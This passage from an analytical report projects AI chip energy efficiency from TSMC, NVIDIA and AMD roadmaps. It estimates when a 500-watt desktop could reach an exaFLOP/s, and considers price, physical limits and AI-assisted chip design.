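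In November TSMC published a larger figure for A14, 50% more energy efficiency than N2P, alongside a power saving of 23%. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (2026) gives the numbers that reconcile the two. The 50% is relative to plain N2P, and the 23% is relative to N2P with improved circuit building blocks, which is already 12% more efficient than plain N2P. Dividing 1.50 by 1.12 gives 1.34, close to the 1.30 that a 23% power saving implies. Customers can instead use the improvement to run chips 14% faster at the same power, which saves much less energy per operation.

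TSMC expects the logic circuits in high-performance chips to become 2.3 times as efficient from its N3P process to A12, according to Hardwareluxx's *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund*. If chips made with A12 go on sale in 2030, four years after Rubin, efficiency would improve by 23% a year, more than double the rate at which Dally found manufacturing had improved NVIDIA's chips. But the projected gain comes from better circuit design as well as better transistors, and it applies only to logic. TSMC promises a smaller gain for on-chip memory, 24% from N2 to A14.

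Much of the rest of the roadmap concerns packaging. TSMC (2026) plans packages in 2028 that hold about ten large processor chips and 20 stacks of memory. It also plans optical links that use half as much power as today's plug-in versions. Larger packages make a machine faster but raise its power draw, and a desktop has little use for optical links between racks.

TSMC has announced nothing beyond 2029. It aims for a 30% improvement in efficiency per generation, according to TweakTown. If three more AI processes follow A12 by 2035 and each meets that aim, the total gain over N3P will be 2.3 × 1.3³, or about 5 times. The gain would be considerably smaller if switching energy fell only 11% per generation, as projected in the IEEE roadmap.

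### NVIDIA's chips after Rubin

NVIDIA plans to release Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. Rubin Ultra will have four processor chips per package and an FP4 rating of 100 petaFLOP/s, compared with two chips and 50 petaFLOP/s for Rubin, according to The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* (2026). Both ratings include sparsity. Doubling the silicon also roughly doubles the power, so Rubin Ultra will probably perform about as many operations per joule as Rubin.

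From Rubin to Rubin Ultra, arithmetic speed will grow faster than memory bandwidth. NVIDIA lists Rubin's bandwidth as 19.2 terabytes per second, a little less than the 22 that Micron's figures suggest, and The Next Platform gives 32 for Rubin Ultra. If dense speed remains 70% of the sparse rating, Rubin Ultra will need about 2,200 operations per byte to stay busy, up from about 1,800 for Rubin.

Feynman could bring a real gain in efficiency. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026) reports that it will stack chips and use custom memory, which could shorten the distance data has to travel. NVIDIA has published no speed or power figures for it. Wccftech expects NVIDIA to manufacture it with A16 (*We Could See the World's First 1.6nm Chips Debut*), though NVIDIA hasn't confirmed this. If A12 improves on A16 as much as A14 improves on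 N2, TSMC's 2.3-fold total implies that moving from N3P to A16 makes logic 1.6 to 1.7 times as efficient. That would be a gain of 27 to 31% a year over the two years between Rubin and Feynman.

The roadmap also includes Groq's LPUs, chips that generate text quickly by keeping the model's weights in SRAM. A rack of 256 does only about eight FP8 operations per byte of memory bandwidth, so little of its arithmetic capacity sits idle during decode. But the rack holds just 128 gigabytes. NVIDIA will add its FP4 format to these chips in 2027 and has not announced a narrower one.

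The roadmap may not help scientific users much. In November, NVIDIA announced the Rubin HPC chip for release in 2028, but didn't disclose whether it would have more FP64 circuitry (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'*, 2026).

These dates may slip. SemiAnalysis reported in July that Kyber, the rack NVIDIA designed to hold 144 Rubin Ultra packages, would not arrive until 2028 because one large circuit board was too hard to manufacture. According to The Next Web's *Nvidia's Kyber AI rack slips to 2028*, NVIDIA had planned to join two existing racks as a substitute but dropped the idea after customers objected. Colette Kress, NVIDIA's interim chief executive, said in November that the roadmap was on track (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026)). The delay wouldn't directly affect a desktop,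 which needs only one package, but it shows that a yearly release schedule depends on more than chip design.

### AMD's twentyfold goal

In June 2025, AMD published a target of making its AI racks 20 times as energy-efficient in 2030 as in 2024, which requires a 1.65-fold improvement each year.

In *Advancing Data Center Sustainability*, AMD measures progress by comparing each year's typical rack with the 2024 rack on three aspects of performance: sustained arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth, and the bandwidth of the links between chips. It weights these differently for training and inference.

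| | Arithmetic speed | Memory bandwidth | Links between chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| Inference | 35% | 50% | 15% |

AMD then divides performance by the rack's power, including its fans and pumps but not the cooling equipment outside it, and gives training and inference equal weight in the final score. Because the score also counts memory and link bandwidth, it can grow at a different rate from FLOP/J. Suppose a new rack has 10 times the arithmetic speed, 4 times the memory bandwidth and 5 times the link bandwidth of the old one, and uses 3 times the power. With simple weighted averages, its score is 2.8 times the old rack's for training, 2.1 times for inference and 2.4 times overall, while its arithmetic per joule is 3.3 times as high.

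The score also includes a shift to narrower number formats. AMD based its training assumptions on Epoch AI's data and its inference assumptions on its engineers' judgement.

| Share of operations | Training, 2024 | Training, 2026 | Inference, 2024 | Inference, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 93% | 65% | 66% | 15% |
| FP8 | 7% | 32% | 34% | 45% |
| FP4 | 0% | 3% | 0% | 40% |

If halving the number of bits doubles the speed, this shift alone makes the arithmetic about 1.2 times as fast in training and 1.7 times in inference.

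AMD commissioned Jonathan Koomey, after whom Koomey's law is named, to analyse historical data and help refine the method. His involvement makes it more credible that the score is a sensible measure, but the 2030 figure is still only a projection from AMD's own product plans.

By mid-2026 AMD estimated that it had reached 4 times its 2024 efficiency, ahead of the planned 3.2 times. A year earlier it had been slightly behind, at 1.7 times instead of 1.9. The 2026 estimate combines measurements with modelled data because AMD didn't yet have full results for its new MI455X chip, but AMD expects the final figure to be within 5% of the estimate. AMD also revised the weights used in the calculation in 2026, so the reported progress depends partly on that change.

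AMD describes the goal as nearly three times the industry's trend from 2018 to 2025, and AMD (2026) puts the fourfold gain at more than double the trend. Both comparisons imply that the industry was improving by a factor of a little under 1.4 a year, close to the rate Epoch AI found for leading chips.

AMD's example of a training run shows that delivered efficiency is much lower than peak FP4 efficiency. A model that takes 9.87 × 10^24 operations to train would need 9 gigawatt-hours on the 2024 racks and 0.45 on the 2030 ones. That is 3 × 10^11 operations per joule in 2024 and 6 × 10^12 in 2030. An exascale desktop needs 2 × 10^15 operations per joule, about 330 times the 2030 figure. AMD also advertises that two racks in 2030 will do the work of 570 in 2024, but its energy figures imply that each new rack will draw about 670 kilowatts instead of 47.

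AMD has met such a goal before. In 2021 it set out to make servers for AI training and scientific computing 30 times as efficient in 2025 as in 2020, and it reached 38 times, an average of 2.07 times a year. AMD calculated that result from the speed of matrix multiplication, in formats such as FP16 for AI and FP64 for science, and the rated power of a server with four GPUs, giving AI most of the weight. Efficiency rose by a factor of 3.9 between 2020 and 2021 alone, when AMD replaced its MI50 with the MI100, its first accelerator with special circuits for multiplying matrices. AMD can't repeat that change, but the result is still good evidence that its engineers set goals they can reach.

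AMD has also suggested that better software and models could raise the total efficiency gain to 100 times by 2030, according to StorageReview's *AMD AI Energy Efficiency Up 4x Since 2024* (2026). Most of the extra gain would come from doing a task with fewer operations rather than from more operations per joule.

### A simple projection

A projection needs a starting efficiency and a rate of growth. NVIDIA's specifications for a 100-megawatt site imply 1.4 × 10^13 dense FP4 FLOP/J, so 1.5 × 10^13 is a reasonable round figure for 2026. The 500-watt target of 2 × 10^15 is 133 times higher. If efficiency grows by a factor g each year, reaching the target takes

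ln 133 ÷ ln g years

The table applies four growth rates. The lowest is the gain from the H100 to Rubin in FP8, and the highest is AMD's plan.

| Growth per year | Basis | Years for 240 W | Years for 500 W | Years for 1,600 W | Speed on 500 W in 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 times | H100 to Rubin, FP8 | 23 | 20 | 15 | 0.09 exaFLOP/s |
| 1.34 times | Whole AI supercomputers | 19 | 17 | 13 | 0.14 exaFLOP/s |
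| 1.40 times | Leading chips, from Epoch AI | 17 | 14 to 15 | 11 | 0.22 exaFLOP/s |
| 1.65 times | AMD's plan | 11 | 10 | 7 to 8 | 1.1 exaFLOP/s |

At the rates of efficiency improvement the industry has recorded, a 500-watt computer in 2036 would fall short of an exaFLOP/s by a factor of 5 to 11, and a 1,600-watt computer would reach 0.3 to 0.7 exaFLOP/s. Only AMD's planned rate would bring a 500-watt computer to an exaFLOP/s by 2036, and AMD's plan runs only to 2030. If the industry matched that rate until 2030 and then improved efficiency by a factor of 1.40 a year, a 500-watt computer would reach about 0.4 exaFLOP/s in 2036 and one exaFLOP/s in 2038 or 2039.

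The projection starts from a data centre's efficiency, and desktops are less efficient. Starting instead from a DGX Station's 9.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J adds about one year to the 500-watt estimate at AMD's rate and nearly two at the slowest rate. Even at AMD's rate, a 500-watt machine would then reach only 0.7 exaFLOP/s in 2036 and one exaFLOP/s slightly later. Starting from the small DGX Spark's 2.1 × 10^12 FLOP/J adds between four and eight years.

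### Other forecasts

None of the other published forecasts and goals is about an exascale desktop, but some are related. In 2022, more than 21 organisations pledged to make semiconductors 1,000 times as efficient within two decades, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Department of Energy Announces Pledges from 21 Organizations* (2022). SLAC, a national laboratory in California, says the aim is to return to doubling efficiency every two years. At that pace, efficiency would reach 32 times today's level by 2036, enough for about 0.24 exaFLOP/s on 500 watts.

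Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, and Philip Wong, its chief scientist, were more optimistic. In their IEEE Spectrum article, *How We'll Reach a 1 Trillion Transistor GPU*, they expected "energy-efficient performance" to triple every two years, or grow by a factor of 1.73 a year. This measure multiplies the gain in energy efficiency by the gain in switching speed, so if the two contribute equally, energy efficiency grows by a factor of only 1.32 a year, near the middle of the recorded rates.

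Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, warned in 2023 that supercomputers might need as much as 500 megawatts within a decade because efficiency wasn't keeping up with speed, as IEEE Spectrum reported. If such a machine were a thousand times as fast as Frontier in FP64, its efficiency would be about 2 × 10^12 FLOP/J. At that efficiency, a 500-watt computer would deliver a thousandth of an exaFLOP/s in FP64.

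Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* estimated that, without a fundamentally new technology, GPUs could reach at most 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s in FP32 before transistors stop shrinking. Rubin already reaches 1.3 × 10^14, and its dense FP4 speed is about 270 times higher. At the same ratio, the limit corresponds to between 0.03 and 0.27 exaFLOP/s in FP4 for a single GPU. A desktop could hold several GPUs if they used little enough power, so the whole machine could exceed this range.

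Forecasting platforms offer little help. Manifold's play-money question *Will compute get a million times more energy efficient by 2075?* stood at 11% after very little trading. A million-fold gain would cut the energy of an FP32 operation to about 0.005 femtojoules. An exascale desktop can use a hundred times that much per operation, and its operations would be in a narrower format, so someone could reasonably bet against the million-fold gain and still expect the desktop. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that the organisers of a 2022 forecasting tournament asked about the price of computing in 2030 and 2050 instead of its energy use.

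### Whether growth can continue

Assuming a constant growth rate gives a 133-fold improvement by 2036 but doesn't identify where it would come from. If better manufacturing contributes a factor of 5, other improvements have to contribute a factor of about 27. Moving from four bits to two or one might provide a factor of 2 to 4, which would leave a factor of 7 to 13 to come from better circuits and moving data shorter distances.

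Even the contribution from number formats is uncertain. Neither NVIDIA's roadmap nor AMD's assumptions for 2026 include a format below four bits, and AMD expects only 3% of training operations to use FP4 this year. The industry can still gain a lot by moving existing work from BF16 and FP8 to FP4, which would raise AMD's score but not the projection above, which already starts in FP4. Applying AMD's rate of 1.65 times a year to FP4 efficiency therefore counts some of this gain twice, so the table's 1.1 exaFLOP/s looks too high.

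Growth should also slow as chips approach the physical ceiling. If the growth rate falls in proportion to the distance left, for example, chips at half the maximum efficiency would improve at half the original rate. With Epoch AI's mean ceiling of 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP/J, this slowdown would add only one to two years to the 500-watt estimates, because the target is a little under half the ceiling. If Frank and Edwards are right about the practical limit, however, conventional chips can improve only about tenfold from today, and a 500-watt machine would never exceed 0.07 exaFLOP/s. Chips would reach that limit around 2033 if efficiency kept growing by a factor of 1.40 a year.

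### Which chips reach desktops, and at what price

Desktop buyers don't always get the newest technology. NVIDIA's last two generations of gaming cards both use TSMC's 4N process. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's next-gen RTX 60 GPUs might not be released until 2028* cites a leaker with a good record who says the next generation may not arrive until 2028. Gaming cards would then have used the same process for six years, and Rubin gaming cards would follow the data-centre version by about two years. At the recorded growth rates, a two-year delay would make a desktop in 2036 slower by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

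NVIDIA has commercial reasons to serve data centres first, since they provided about 93% of its revenue in the latest quarter and memory is scarce. Desktops don't have to come later, though. The DGX Station already uses a data-centre chip, and TSMC's schedule favours small devices in one respect, because A14, intended for phones and PCs, should reach volume production a year before A12. A company like Apple could use A14 for a desktop chip without waiting for NVIDIA.

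Price is a more serious obstacle. Some sellers now list the RTX 5090 for more than $9,000. For data-centre chips, Lockwood (2026) estimates in *GTC 2026 recap* that Rubin might cost nearly five times as much per watt as Blackwell. He bases this on NVIDIA's habit of pricing chips according to the revenue they can earn, not on a published price. If he is right, higher prices offset much of the efficiency gain for customers, and the electricity they save matters little.

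If performance per dollar keeps growing 49% a year, the price of an exaFLOP/s of FP4 will fall by 2036 from nearly $12 million to about $220,000 with DGX Stations, and from about $3 million to $56,000 with gaming cards. So even if the efficiency target were met, an exascale desktop in 2036 would probably cost as much as a car or a house. Given recent price increases, the lower figure looks too low.

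### AI-assisted chip design

All of these projections assume that chip design keeps improving at roughly its past pace. AI could change that pace. Designing a chip involves a huge number of choices about circuits, layout, data movement and software, and a computer can test many of them in simulation. An AI system that explored those choices well could find designs human engineers would miss or not have time to try. Companies that sell chip-design software already use machine learning to arrange circuits, but it is unclear how much further it can go.

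A fivefold gain in efficiency from manufacturing over ten years works out to a factor of roughly 1.18 a year. If total efficiency grows 1.40 times a year, design must contribute the remaining factor of 1.19. If AI doubled the pace of design improvements, so that two years' worth arrived every year, while manufacturing improved no faster, total efficiency would grow about 1.67 times a year. That is slightly above AMD's plan, and the 500-watt target would take between nine and ten years. If total efficiency were instead growing 1.28 times a year to begin with, the same doubling would raise the rate to about 1.39, and the target would still take nearly 15 years.

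Faster design helps only while there are improvements left to find. Most of the gains Dally identified came from narrower number formats and from instructions that each perform more operations, and both are close to their limits. An AI system that found every remaining gain by 2030 would deliver them sooner but not make them larger. To reach the target, it would have to find something new, such as a way to run dense circuits reliably at much lower voltage or to avoid most data movement. Such a discovery is possible, and that is the best reason to doubt a projection based on past trends.

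Manufacturing is harder to speed up, because every new process has to work on physical wafers, which take months to pass through a factory. A14's timetable is typical. TSMC announced it in 2025 and had a design kit ready in late 2026. The kit contains the rules and models that customers need to design chips for the process. TSMC expects trial production in the second half of 2027 and volume production a year later. Products can take longer to appear. Wccftech reports that A16 should enter mass production at the end of 2026 but that chips made with it will appear in 2027 or 2028.

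A change that needs only a new design on an existing process could therefore reach desktops within perhaps two or three years. A new kind of transistor would take longer. The steps from design kit to finished product seem to take about three years for these processes. At that pace, a transistor discovered with AI's help would have to be ready for chip designers by about 2033 to appear in a desktop in 2036. TSMC would first need time to turn the discovery into a process that works across billions of transistors, so the discovery would probably have to come before 2030.
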